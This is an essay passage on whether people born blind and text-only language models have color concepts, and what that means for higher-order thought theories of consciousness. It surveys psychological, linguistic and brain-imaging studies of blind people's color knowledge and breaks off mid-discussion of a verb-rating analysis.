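# Color Concepts without Color Experience: People Born Blind, Text-Only Language Models and Higher-Order Thought

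## What is the question, and why does higher-order thought theory raise it?

People who have been blind from birth use the words "red" and "green" in ordinary conversation. They know that ripe tomatoes are red, and that sighted people need light to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Language models, computer programs that learn from written text, also produce correct sentences about color, even if they have never received an image. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether these people and programs have the same color concepts as sighted people, thinner concepts that go by the same names, or, in the case of the programs, no color concepts at all. A concept here is a component of thoughts. For example, the concept of red is the part that the thought that tomatoes are red shares with the thought that blood is red.

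The disagreement bears on higher-order thought theory, a theory of consciousness that the philosopher David Rosenthal has defended since the 1980s. According to the theory, a person consciously sees red only if they also have a suitable thought about seeing it, with roughly the content "I am seeing red". Nobody can have that thought without the concepts in it, so defenders of the theory need to explain who has the concept of seeing red and how they acquired it.

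### Red, seeing red, and what seeing red is like

The concept of red applies to tomatoes, bricks and other things with surfaces, while the concept of seeing red applies to perceivers. A tomato in a closed cupboard is red even though nobody sees it, and someone who stares at a green patch and then at a white wall may see a reddish afterimage even though nothing on the wall is red. Knowing what it is like to see red is different from both, because it is knowledge about the experience itself, and people ordinarily get it by having the experience. Philosophers disagree about whether this knowledge requires a special concept that only experience can supply.

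A small child who sorts red bricks from blue ones probably has the concept of red and may never have had a thought about anybody's seeing. But the child still has the experience of seeing red. A woman born without any color vision would not, and she might work in a packing plant with a meter that speaks the color of whatever she points it at. She sorts the tomatoes correctly and knows that the red ones are ripe. She plausibly has the concept of red, though she does not know what seeing red is like. She also has some concept of seeing red, since she knows that her colleagues do by eye what she does by meter. A thinker with the same meter but no notion of minds or experiences would lack even that. It could think that this tomato is red and that red tomatoes sell first, but it could never think that anyone sees red. A philosopher who ties the concept of red to visual experience will reply that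 a meter cannot supply the whole concept. That may be right, but it would need an argument about the concept of red, not the concept of seeing.

"Seeing red" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes a simple concept of seeing that rests on the ability to follow the direction of someone's eyes. In this sense, a person sees green if their eyes point toward something green, and one can think that they see green without ascribing a mental state to anyone. A blind person could easily have this concept, and perhaps a monkey could too. Higher-order thought theory needs a richer concept of seeing, one that does ascribe a mental state.

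### The theory, step by step

The theory starts from the observation that perception can occur without consciousness. One standard case is blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet they do remarkably well when asked to guess whether a grating there is horizontal or vertical. They can also reach for objects in the blind region with about 80 percent or more of normal accuracy. What do these perceptions lack that ordinary conscious ones have?

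In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2026) bases the answer on the common-sense view that a mental state is not conscious if the person in it is wholly unaware of being in it. Philosophers call this the transitivity principle, because "conscious of" takes an object, as a transitive verb does. The principle looks circular because it explains consciousness in terms of awareness. Rosenthal replies that awareness need not itself be conscious. In subliminal perception, for instance, people are aware of things without being consciously aware of them.

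Only some kinds of awareness make a state conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, imagine a man who learns that he is jealous only when someone he trusts tells him. He is then aware of his jealousy, but it may be no more conscious than before. They conclude that the awareness must seem direct and unmediated to the subject. It must also be awareness of *oneself* as being in the state, because awareness of another person's jealousy, however direct, would not make that person's jealousy conscious. With both conditions added, the principle is that a state is conscious when its subject is appropriately aware of herself as being in it.

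Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, require only that awareness of a mental state seem direct to the subject. An inference may have produced the awareness, so long as the subject does not notice the inference. Someone might unconsciously register the spring in his step, conclude that he is cheerful, and thereby become conscious of his cheerfulness. Other versions of the theory are stricter and require the state itself to cause the awareness. The difference hardly matters for a sighted person looking at a tomato, but it matters a good deal for someone who has no visual states, because on the stricter version nothing could cause the thought that one is seeing red.

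The next step is to argue that this awareness is a thought. The philosopher William Lycan, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* sets out, reasoned that to be aware of something is to represent it, so a conscious state is one that another of the subject's states represents. This leaves open what sort of representation it is. Lycan long thought that it was a kind of inner sense, resembling perception. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that no sense organ is known for perceiving one's own mental states, and that perceiving always involves sensory qualities of its own. When people see red, their visual state has a sensory quality, but there is no good reason to posit a second layer of qualities by which they sense that state. They conclude that the awareness is a thought. This argument works by elimination, so it depends on having considered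 every candidate. Lycan later gave up inner sense without adopting the thought view. He came to think that attention to a state could make a person aware of it without representing it.

According to higher-order thought theory, a person who consciously sees a red tomato has both a visual state, called the target, and a separate thought to the effect that "I, myself, am seeing red". The thought has to be an affirmation, because wondering whether one is seeing red does not make one aware of seeing red. It is normally unconscious. If every such thought had to be conscious, each would need a further thought about it, and so on without end. Nobody can therefore confirm the theory by looking inward and finding the thoughts. Rosenthal presents them as theoretical posits, to be judged by what they explain.

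### The concept inside the thought

Thoughts consist of concepts, and from this the problem follows quickly:

1. A person's seeing red is conscious, as seeing red, only if she has a suitable thought that she is seeing red.
2. She can have a thought only if she has the concepts in it.
3. The thought that she is seeing red contains the concept of seeing red.
4. So nobody who lacks the concept of seeing red can consciously see red as such.

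A defender can weaken the third premise. Perhaps the thought describes the visual state by comparing it with others, as darker or more orange, without using a separate concept for red. But the thought must still include some concept of a sensory state, or it would be about the tomato rather than the visual state.

Some rival theories avoid this problem better than others. If a state is conscious because of what it does in perception and action, whether or not its subject is aware of it, the subject needs no concept of seeing. Inner-sense theorists can also do without that concept, since they usually hold that the higher-order state resembles a perception and need not contain concepts. Peter Carruthers once proposed requiring only a readiness to have higher-order thoughts, rather than actual ones. This helps less, because the conscious states must still be available to a system that can apply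 concepts of experience.

Critics have long used the requirement against the theory. Cats and human infants probably have no concept of an experience, so the theory seems to imply that they have no conscious experiences, which most people find hard to believe. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro replies that an animal may lack the concept of an experience of green and still have the simpler concept of seeing green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the ambiguity described above. The simpler concept ascribes no mental state if it is only about where eyes are pointing, and if it does ascribe one, it is less plausible that most animals have it. Gennaro still maintains that there is good evidence that several species have thoughts about mental states.

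Higher-order thought theory also faces a difficulty about how people learn the concept of seeing red. If only someone who has consciously seen red can have the concept, it is hard to understand how anybody could consciously see red for the first time, because that experience would require a thought that uses a concept they don't yet have. The concept might, however, develop from unconscious seeing or arrive together with the first conscious experience. If people can instead acquire it from conversation or theory, the first experience is less puzzling for anyone old enough to have learned the concept that way, though not for infants. But people who have never seen anything could then acquire the concept too. They could presumably think "I am seeing red" with no visual state for the thought to be about, and defenders of the theory would have to say what, if anything, they experience.

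This is why people born blind are a useful test. If they have the concept of seeing red, they did not get it by seeing.

### Text-only models and speakers born blind

A text-only model is a second, more extreme case of the same kind. A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", for example, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In training, a program repeats this prediction over a large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the words that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly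 a hundred thousand years to read that much text.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space of many dimensions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes an early method in which one number in the vector for "dog" might record how often "dog" occurs together with "bark". Current models arrive at their numbers as they learn to predict. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) explains that, as a result, tokens from similar contexts tend to lie close together. Even with no pictures involved, one would expect "crimson" to lie near "scarlet", because people write similar things about crimson and scarlet objects.

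It is natural to compare text-only language models with people born blind because both got most of their information about how red things look from the words of sighted people. In support of this, the 2026 paper *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* describes evidence that blind people categorize colors less uniformly than sighted people do, apparently in line with differences in their experience of color language.

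The comparison also bears on an argument about machines from 1990, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything. He held that they need a causal connection to the world through the senses, so the symbol "RED" would need grounding in seeing red. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) draws on blindness to argue that the grounding need not be visual. Blind children use "look", "see" and the color words appropriately from an early age, and their grammar develops on the same timetable as that of sighted children. If language depended on vision, they should learn it late. This evidence counts against a special role for vision, but it does not show that a speaker could do without senses altogether, because blind children still have other senses.

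Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers the more extreme possibility of a "pure thinker/talker", a being that can think and converse but has no senses beyond a channel for language. He argues that such a being is possible and that it could think about Barack Obama or water because the words it receives trace back causally to them. It could also use "red" knowledgeably, but its understanding would be partial, relying on other speakers or on abstract structure, like that of Mary, the color scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has lived only in a black-and-white room. Chalmers presents this limit as plausible more than he argues for it. He does not claim that language models are pure thinker/talkers, since that would depend on whether they think at all.

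In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that BERT, an early text-only model, placed a sensory adjective closer to its synonym than to its antonym in about 72 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. They compare this with what blind people learn about visual properties from language, but point out that the main difference is that blind people can also touch and hear. Philosophers sometimes mention Helen Keller as a mind nearly cut off from the senses, but as Chalmers notes, even she had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses. She was also not born deaf or blind.

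A blind person's other senses help her with the concept of red by letting her attach words to things. She can hold a shirt, ask what color it is, and get an answer about that shirt from someone who is looking at it. Her other senses may matter more for the concept of *seeing* red. She has conscious experiences of sound and texture, knows that hearing a trumpet differs from hearing a flute, and can think of seeing red and seeing green as differing in some comparable way. It is doubtful that a text-only model has any sensory states to reason from. Its text input counts as a sense if any input channel does, but probably not if a sense requires experience.

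The two cases therefore support different conclusions. A blind person may have learned a fact about color from conversation, touch, reasoning about her other senses, or several of these. When a text-only model gets the same fact right, the information must have been recoverable from text, its only source. That would show that a blind person *could* have learned the fact from language alone, but not that she did, and she has had far less text to learn from. The model's success would also leave open whether it has a concept of red or only a good record of how people use the word.

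## What do people born blind know about color?

Color is a hard test of what someone can learn without sight, because no other sense detects it. In *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Ostarek and Bottini (2021) recommend color over words such as "glimmer", whose meaning a blind person might partly work out from sounds or textures. Psychologists have tested blind adults on color since the 1970s. Their results depend a good deal on whether they asked how colors resemble one another, what color particular things are, or why things have their colors. The studies are small, with 6 to 46 blind participants, and differ in how early participants' blindness had to begin.

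### How colors relate to one another

Sighted people's judgments of color similarity fit a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, tested whether blind people know this circle. Her participants were 48 college students: 16 who were totally blind by the age of six months, 16 who had lost their sight later, at about 15 on average, and 16 who could see. Each student ranked 36 print or braille cards, one for each pair of nine color names (red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet), from the most similar pair to the least. Marmor told them to count two colors as similar if they blend into each other, as white blends through gray into black.

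A statistical method called multidimensional scaling turns a ranking like this into a map. It converts each rank into a distance, small for the pairs a person ranked as similar and large for the others. It then starts with nine points in random positions and moves them until the distances between them match the converted ranks as closely as possible. The method uses no information about color except the person's judgments. It could also reconstruct a rough map of a country from a table of the distances between towns.

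Marmor used a version of the method that allows people to differ. Everyone in a group shares one map, but each person can stretch or shrink its two axes. For person *k*, the distance between colors *i* and *j* is

d(i, j, k) = √[ w(k,1)·(x(i,1) − x(j,1))² + w(k,2)·(x(i,2) − x(j,2))² ]

where the x's are the colors' coordinates on the shared map and the w's are that person's weights for the two axes. The method also gives the share of the variation in each person's ranking that the group's map explains.

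All three groups produced a circle with the colors in nearly the same order. The early-blind group differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. But the early-blind group's map fitted its members less well, explaining 44 percent of the variation in their rankings, compared with 79 percent for the sighted group. It explained more than half the variation for only 7 of the 16 early-blind participants, but for every sighted one. The figures for individual early-blind students ranged from 8 percent to 83 percent, close to the sighted maximum of 87 percent. So knowledge of the color circle varies widely among people born blind, from about as good as sighted people's to almost none. Ranking 36 cards consistently is also demanding. Students with higher verbal intelligence scores fitted their group's map better, and this was as true of sighted students as of blind ones.

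The blind students were probably not just reciting the order of the rainbow. Five of them told Marmor that they had used the spectrum or a color wheel, and ten said they had not thought of it, but the first group's circle was no better than the second's. Someone relying only on the order of the rainbow would also be likely to place red and violet far apart, because they are at opposite ends of it, but they are close together on the circle.

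Marmor's result surprised her, because Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had reported in 1975 that six adults blind from birth, ranking the same nine color names, showed almost no trace of a circle and instead grouped the colors into a warm cluster and a cool one. Marmor suspected that six people were too few to show the range of blind people's knowledge, and that differences in age might also matter. In their full study, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper reported that all their totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal color vision, although some overlapped with color-blind people.

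In the same study, color-blind participants who ranked the *names* of colors produced the normal circle, but when they ranked the colors themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They evidently knew, presumably from language, about differences they could not see well. One participant was a rod monochromat, a person who sees light and dark but no colors, and this person's ranking of the names was fairly close to normal. This is only one case, but it suggests that a person can learn the circle without having experienced any color.

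A 2018 study by Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis also found that some blind people rate color similarities accurately enough to yield something like the color wheel, according to *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021). In 2021 Saysani and his colleagues asked 12 congenitally blind people with no residual vision and 20 sighted people to place nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry. The blind participants agreed with one another less than the sighted participants did (.35 versus .49, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the two groups' average ratings were very similar. Both groups placed red toward "hot" and blue toward "cold".

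Differences between these maps are easy to overinterpret. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, showed that noisier answers from children could explain a claimed subtle difference between their color maps and adults'. Blind participants' maps could differ for the same reason if they guess about some pairs. Bosten and Franklin also doubt that scaling reveals anything about what color experience is like. Shepard and Cooper's color-blind participants illustrate the problem, since they produced a normal map of the color names despite their abnormal color vision. Similarly, a circle drawn from a blind person's judgments shows that she knows how the colors relate, but gives no reason to think that she has anything like visual experience of them.

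### Redder, heavier

In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, Bedny and Kim asked 20 congenitally blind and 15 sighted adults to rate how natural color comparisons sound. "This red fruit is redder than the other red fruit" sounds natural, while "this red fruit is redder than the blue fruit" sounds odd. As the title indicates, one purple thing can be redder than another, but one blue thing cannot. Working this out takes more than a list or ordering of color names, because it requires some grasp that each name covers a range of shades and that the range for purple extends toward red while the range for blue does not.

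Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, asked 92 people whether red or yellow is heavier. Of these, 46 had become totally blind before the age of three and had no memory of color. The other 46 were sighted and matched to the blind participants for age, sex, education and language. The reported statistics correspond to 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind participants choosing red. Both results are above chance, so the association does not depend on having seen the colors, but it was significantly weaker among the blind participants. Barilari and colleagues conclude that people can learn the association from language and that seeing may strengthen it. This conclusion is reasonable, though it rests on one question with two possible answers.

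### The colors of particular things

A person could know that red is close to orange without knowing that strawberries are red. Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2007) tested knowledge of objects' colors by asking blind and sighted people which of three things was the odd one out. One set was a banana, a pineapple and a lime, according to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*. The blind participants were less likely to choose by color, but the groups did not differ on household items, where color matters less.

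Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the blind participants named the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately, and even those who correctly said that bananas are yellow gave color less weight when they judged similarity. One could say that color is less central to their conception of a banana, the collection of beliefs they associate with it, but it does not follow that "yellow" means something different to them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) raises the possibility that another sense compensates, and its title indicates that this sense is touch, which is what *haptic* refers to. In that study, early-blind and sighted people rated how strongly words are associated with each of six senses, including touch, hearing and the sense of the body's interior.

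Blind participants in a study of animal appearance did not know many of the animals' colors. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, once each by shape, skin texture and color. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, and then compared the groups. The correlation between blind and sighted participants, where 1 is perfect agreement, was .81 for shape and .77 for texture, but only .35 for color. The sighted participants consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. The blind participants did not form these groups or share another scheme, and one person's color piles had little in common with another's.

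If blind people learn about appearance mainly from sighted people's descriptions, they should know most about whatever is easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues measured this with the labels that sighted participants gave their piles, using

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

where nᵢ is how often people used label *i* and N is the total number of labels. D is the chance that two labels picked at random are the same. It came to .47 for color, .17 for texture and .11 for shape. Color was therefore the easiest to put into words and the one on which the groups agreed least.

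Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is, and the blind participants' mistakes fit this. Asked whether an animal has skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30 percent said that elephants have fur, and 50 percent said that hippos do. These are sensible guesses for someone who knows that both are mammals, since most mammals have fur. Most blind participants also said that sharks have scales, which is true, but the scales are too fine to see easily, and most sighted participants said skin. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inferring appearance in this way works well for shape and tolerably for texture. It works badly for color, because animals as different as swans, sheep and polar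 bears are all white.

Another possible explanation is that people rarely mention the colors of animals, even though they easily could. Or a fact such as "polar bears are white" may be harder to remember for someone who has no memory of white to connect it with. Kim and colleagues concede that their data cannot fully rule out this second explanation. But the difficulty cannot be general, because blind people do learn many color facts about things that matter to them. Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s, knew that her dog was golden, that milk is white and that grass is green.

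### Why things have the colors they have

Nothing else about bananas would lead anyone to expect them to be yellow, so their color is an arbitrary fact. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted adults to compare knowledge of such facts with an understanding of how color works. When asked to name the colors of 54 objects, the blind participants agreed with one another much less than the sighted ones did. Summarizing this work and the animal study in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report that about half of the blind participants and all of the sighted ones called bananas yellow and polar bears white.

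The researchers then asked how likely it is, on a scale from 1 to 7, that two objects of the same kind picked at random would have the same color. Both groups thought that two lemons probably would and that two cars probably would not. Unlike with cars, they expected the same color in artifacts whose color has a function, such as stop signs. As a check, the researchers also asked how likely it is that two people would use the objects for the same purpose, and the pattern reversed, with high ratings for cars and low ratings for natural things. The participants were therefore treating color as something nature fixes in a lemon and a manufacturer chooses for a car, not just rating some objects as more uniform in every way.

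Participants might have answered these questions from memory, having heard that stop signs are red. The most informative part of the study therefore used invented objects whose colors nobody had ever heard, which Indiana Public Media's *How blind and sighted people understand color* describes as coming from a remote island. The two groups again gave the same pattern of answers. Their answers matched more closely than they had for real objects, where blind participants were a little less confident that two natural things of the same kind would share a color. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, says that conversation conveys an in-depth understanding of color better than it conveys arbitrary color facts. Thinkers in a long tradition going back to the philosopher John Locke would have predicted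 the reverse.

In 2025 Hauptman and colleagues tested a prediction of the same idea. They asked 19 congenitally blind adults, who had at most minimal light perception, and 59 sighted adults how many colors various artifacts are likely to have. The 60 artifacts came in pairs of the same shape, and only one object in each pair benefits from having many colors. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. Both groups gave higher estimates for the objects that benefit from many colors, by about the same margin. A separate group of sighted people had rated how much each object's function benefits from many colors, and these ratings correlated with the estimates at .82 for blind participants and .84 for sighted ones.

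Blind and sighted participants sometimes reached their answers differently. One sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colorful, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colors catch a child's attention. When the researchers looked only at the difference between the two objects in each pair, one sighted group's answers matched another's at .86, but the blind group's matched the sighted group's at only .51. Sighted people probably relied on particular books and candies they remembered seeing, which blind people could not do.

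### Word statistics or inference?

Psychologists agree that blind people learn about color largely from language, but disagree about how they do so. Marmor's early-blind participants said they had learned about color from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice about how to dress. Marmor also pointed to clues in the language itself. If a dictionary describes yellow as less red than orange, a reader can infer part of the color circle. A listener can do the same from hearing people say "bluish green" but never "bluish yellow."

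Language also offers more indirect clues. In 2019, Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan responded to the animal study with a letter titled "Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge." Distributional semantics here refers to what one can learn about a word from the words around it. Someone who keeps track of these patterns, even unknowingly, could learn about appearance without hearing it described or reasoning about kinds.

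Lupyan tested this idea on color with van Paridon and Liu. They took word vectors, which reflect the contexts in which words occur, and subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot". The result is a direction that runs from cold to hot. They then measured how closely the vector for a color word points in that direction, using the cosine of the angle between the two:

position of "blue" from cold to hot = cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**)

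They did this for all nine color words and all 17 scales in the 2021 data from Saysani and his colleagues. With vectors from a collection of fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the computed position predicted a rise of .68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and .46 in blind people's. Vectors from much larger collections of text predicted the ratings less well. The researchers suggest this is because fiction contains more phrases in which people turn blue with cold or green with jealousy.

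A program can learn these associations without sentences that state them. It can learn that yellow goes with ripe, for example, because both words appear near "banana". Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, deleted every sentence in which a color word and one of the scale words appeared together, such as "the fire was red hot", and recomputed the vectors. The predictions were as good as before. They then asked 100 people to name something that links each pair and deleted the sentences containing the most common answers. The predictions became markedly worse. Some loss was to be expected, since this deletion removed 31 percent of the text and the first only 1 percent, but another deletion that removed 80 percent did less damage.

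Ordinary text therefore contains the information, but blind people may not learn it by tracking word patterns. If exposure to fiction taught people these associations, heavy readers should match the vectors from fiction more closely, but among 100 sighted students they did not. Van Paridon and colleagues suggest that the students may all have been exposed to enough language already.

Word statistics are also a poor guide to some colors. In a second letter about the animal study, Markus Ostarek, Jeroen van Paridon and Guillermo Montero-Melis argued that sighted people's language does little to help blind people learn the typical colors of animals. Ostarek and Bottini likewise call it surprisingly difficult to extract an animal's usual color from what sighted people say. People tend to mention a color when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues cite a finding that some smaller language models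 give "green" as the color of bananas, apparently because writers have more reason to mention a banana's color when it is green.

This weakens one argument in the animal study. Kim and colleagues showed that sighted people can easily describe animal colors, but a blind listener learns only from what people actually say. If they seldom mention that crows are black, her not knowing this isn't evidence that she prefers inference to description. The mistakes about elephants and sharks are also not decisive. The word "elephant" appears in many of the same contexts as the names of furry mammals, so a learner relying on word patterns might make the same mistake as one reasoning about kinds.

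The invented objects give stronger evidence of inference. Nobody has written about their colors, so participants had to apply something they already knew to a new case, and they distinguished between natural things, ordinary artifacts and artifacts whose color has a function. The study of how many colors things have also suggests inference, but a further result from Hauptman and colleagues calls for caution. They put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, and its estimates correlated at about .5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Like people, it gave more colors to fairy tale books than to manuals. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model had learned anything like a causal theory or had drawn on remembered text. Its explanations do not settle the question, since it justified one answer by referring to the manuals it had seen.

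The two accounts are largely compatible. People can learn from word patterns that, for example, manufacturers choose the colors of cars, and can then use what they have learned to reason about things nobody has described. A vague association, such as blue with cold, needs no reasoning, but the judgments about invented artifacts are hard to explain without it. A person also hears far less language than a large model trains on, so being able to work out a color is more useful to her than having to remember it.

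### Evidence from the brain

Brain imaging can show whether blind and sighted people use the same regions when they think about color. In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned 12 people born blind, three of whom had faint light perception, and 14 sighted people while they heard words. They used fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Some of the words named things only sight reveals, such as "red" and "rainbow". The researchers compared each with words of a similar type for things blind people can perceive, such as "square" and "rain".

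Words for purely visual things produced more activity in an upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe in the blind participants, but not in the sighted ones. This region, near the temple, also responds to abstract words. Alfonso Caramazza, the senior author, said in BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) that a blind person knows what "red" means the way anyone knows what "justice" means, by hearing and reading about it. Interviews partly fit this comparison. In *Non-visual colour*, people who had never had color vision showed detailed knowledge of colors and even had favorites, though color was more abstract to them than to people who had lost their color vision.

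But the experiment also found a difference between "red" and "justice". A neighboring part of the temporal lobe responded more to words like "freedom" than to words like "red" and "rainbow". The stronger response to "freedom" than to "rainbow" appeared in both groups. Justice is not a thing or a visible feature of things, and blind people know that red is a visible feature. Their brains apparently register this kind of distinction even when they can perceive neither red nor justice.

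Xiaoying Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain*, studied what blind and sighted people know about the colors of objects. They found that the upper anterior temporal region represented this knowledge in both groups, while regions of the visual system did so only in sighted people. They concluded that the brain stores color knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language and thought. Sighted people have both, and people born blind have only the second. Even the visual form may depend partly on language, since *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) links how sighted people's visual cortex stores object knowledge to its connection with the language system.

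Color may be unusual among visual concepts in how much brain activity differs between blind and sighted people. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, found no especially large differences between the two groups anywhere in the cortex when they thought about animals or about events such as flashing and sparkling. They note that earlier studies of color words did find activity in the visual areas of sighted people that was missing in blind people. The reason for this contrast, they say, is unclear.

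The scans alone don't show whether blind and sighted people have the same concept of red. One region can serve many different thoughts, so activity in the shared region does not guarantee the same content. Nor does the missing visual activity in blind people show that their concept is different. In sighted people, that activity might be part of the concept of red, or it might be a memory or image that the concept calls up, much as the word "lemon" can make someone's mouth water without the watering being part of what "lemon" means. Deciding between these descriptions requires a view about what belongs to a concept and what merely accompanies it.

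## What do people born blind understand about seeing?

The thought "I am seeing red" requires both knowledge of color and the richer concept of seeing, which ascribes a mental state. A person born blind has never been in that state, so she learns about it from what other people say and do, and by comparing it with her other senses.

### What Kelli meant by "look"

Landau and Gleitman tested how Kelli, the blind girl who knew at four that grass is green, understood words for seeing. In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (1984), they report giving the same instructions to Kelli at age three and to four blindfolded sighted children of the same age. When told to look at a table, the sighted children turned their covered eyes toward it. They did this even when told to look with their hands. Kelli kept her head still and ran her hands all over the table.

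She distinguished "look" from "touch". When told to touch the table, she only tapped or banged it. When told to touch it but not look at it, she banged it, and when then told she could look, she explored all its surfaces. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*, Landau recalls that blind children told to "look up" reached into the space above them, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. In *A blind child's meaning for look*, Murphy (1987) repeated the experiments with a totally blind three-year-old boy. He too explored objects by hand when told to look at them, and he responded differently to "touch", "listen" and "taste". Landau and Gleitman conclude that, for blind and sighted children alike, "look" means to explore with the main sense they use to find out about objects.

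Kelli understood that sighted people look differently from the way she did. When asked to let her mother touch something, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. When asked to let her mother see the back of her pants, she turned her back to her mother, whichever way she had been facing. When asked to keep her mother from seeing an object, she put her body between the object and her mother.

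Passing all three tests at age three is impressive, but Kelli could have done it with only the simple concept of seeing. She could have held things up, turned around and blocked the view just by knowing that a clear line must run from a person's eyes to an object, without thinking about mental states. Better evidence is that she also understood that sighted people could perceive colors and she could not (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019, *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*). Her own eyes could point at a shirt as well as her mother's could, so to make sense of the difference, she had to think that her mother had a way of finding things out that Kelli lacked.

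Some of what Kelli believed about seeing was wrong. Bedny and Saxe (2012), in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, recount that at six she said people who closed their eyes could see through their mouths, as long as there was no food in them. But a person can have a concept of something and still be mistaken about it, and Kelli could hardly have held a false belief about seeing without some concept of seeing.

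To find out how Kelli had learned these words, Landau and Gleitman went through 15 hours of videotape of her and her mother. As they expected, her mother said "look" and "see" mostly when Kelli had something within reach, but she used nearly all common verbs that way. The grammar was more informative, because of those verbs, only "look" and "see" came before whole clauses, as in "Let's see if Granny's home." The verb "put" can't be used this way. The pattern is a clue that seeing, unlike putting, is a way of finding out whether something is so.

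### Peeking, staring and sparkling

Landau and Gleitman asked a woman born blind to define about twenty verbs related to vision. She explained that to notice something is to perceive and understand it as well as see it, and that a person could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its color. Her definition involves more than where the eyes are pointing, because it distinguishes having something in view from being aware of it.

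One person's definitions are hard to compare with another's, so Bedny and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people born blind, with at most minimal light perception, and 22 sighted people. Each participant spent six to eight hours rating 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 266 sighted people rated some of the pairs online, and their ratings served as the standard of comparison. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the blind group's average ratings correlated with this standard at .81 and the sighted group's at .84. For verbs of light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", the correlations were .93 for the blind group and .91 for the sighted group.

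Both groups separated brief looks ("peek", "glance", "glimpse") from long, intense ones ("stare", "gawk", "leer"). They also arranged verbs for emitting light by brightness, with "flash" near "blaze", and by steadiness, with "flash" near "twinkle". Blind participants agreed with one another about these verbs as much as sighted participants did, but this is not true of color similarity. Bedny and colleagues suggest that people have more reason to learn the verbs. A listener can infer a good deal about what someone now knows from whether they stared or peeked, but little from a strawberry being red.

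High agreement does not guarantee the same understanding. Molly Lewis and her colleagues predicted these ratings well from a language model's word vectors, so a participant who knew only which verbs people use in similar ways might have given similar answers. Bedny and colleagues doubt this happened, partly because such ratings usually correlate with performance on other tasks. But they concede that single words are probably the easiest case. If Abigail glances at Leo's face across the room, the meaning of "glance" doesn't settle whether she now knows his eye color, his mood, or the color of his shoes.

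Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, used a language model to look for differences that the ratings might hide. They represented each verb by a vector of 300 numbers and searched for the selection of those numbers that best reproduced each group's ratings for each class of verb. They then measured how far two selections, U and V, overlap:

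overlap = 2 · |U ∩ V| / (|U| + |V|)

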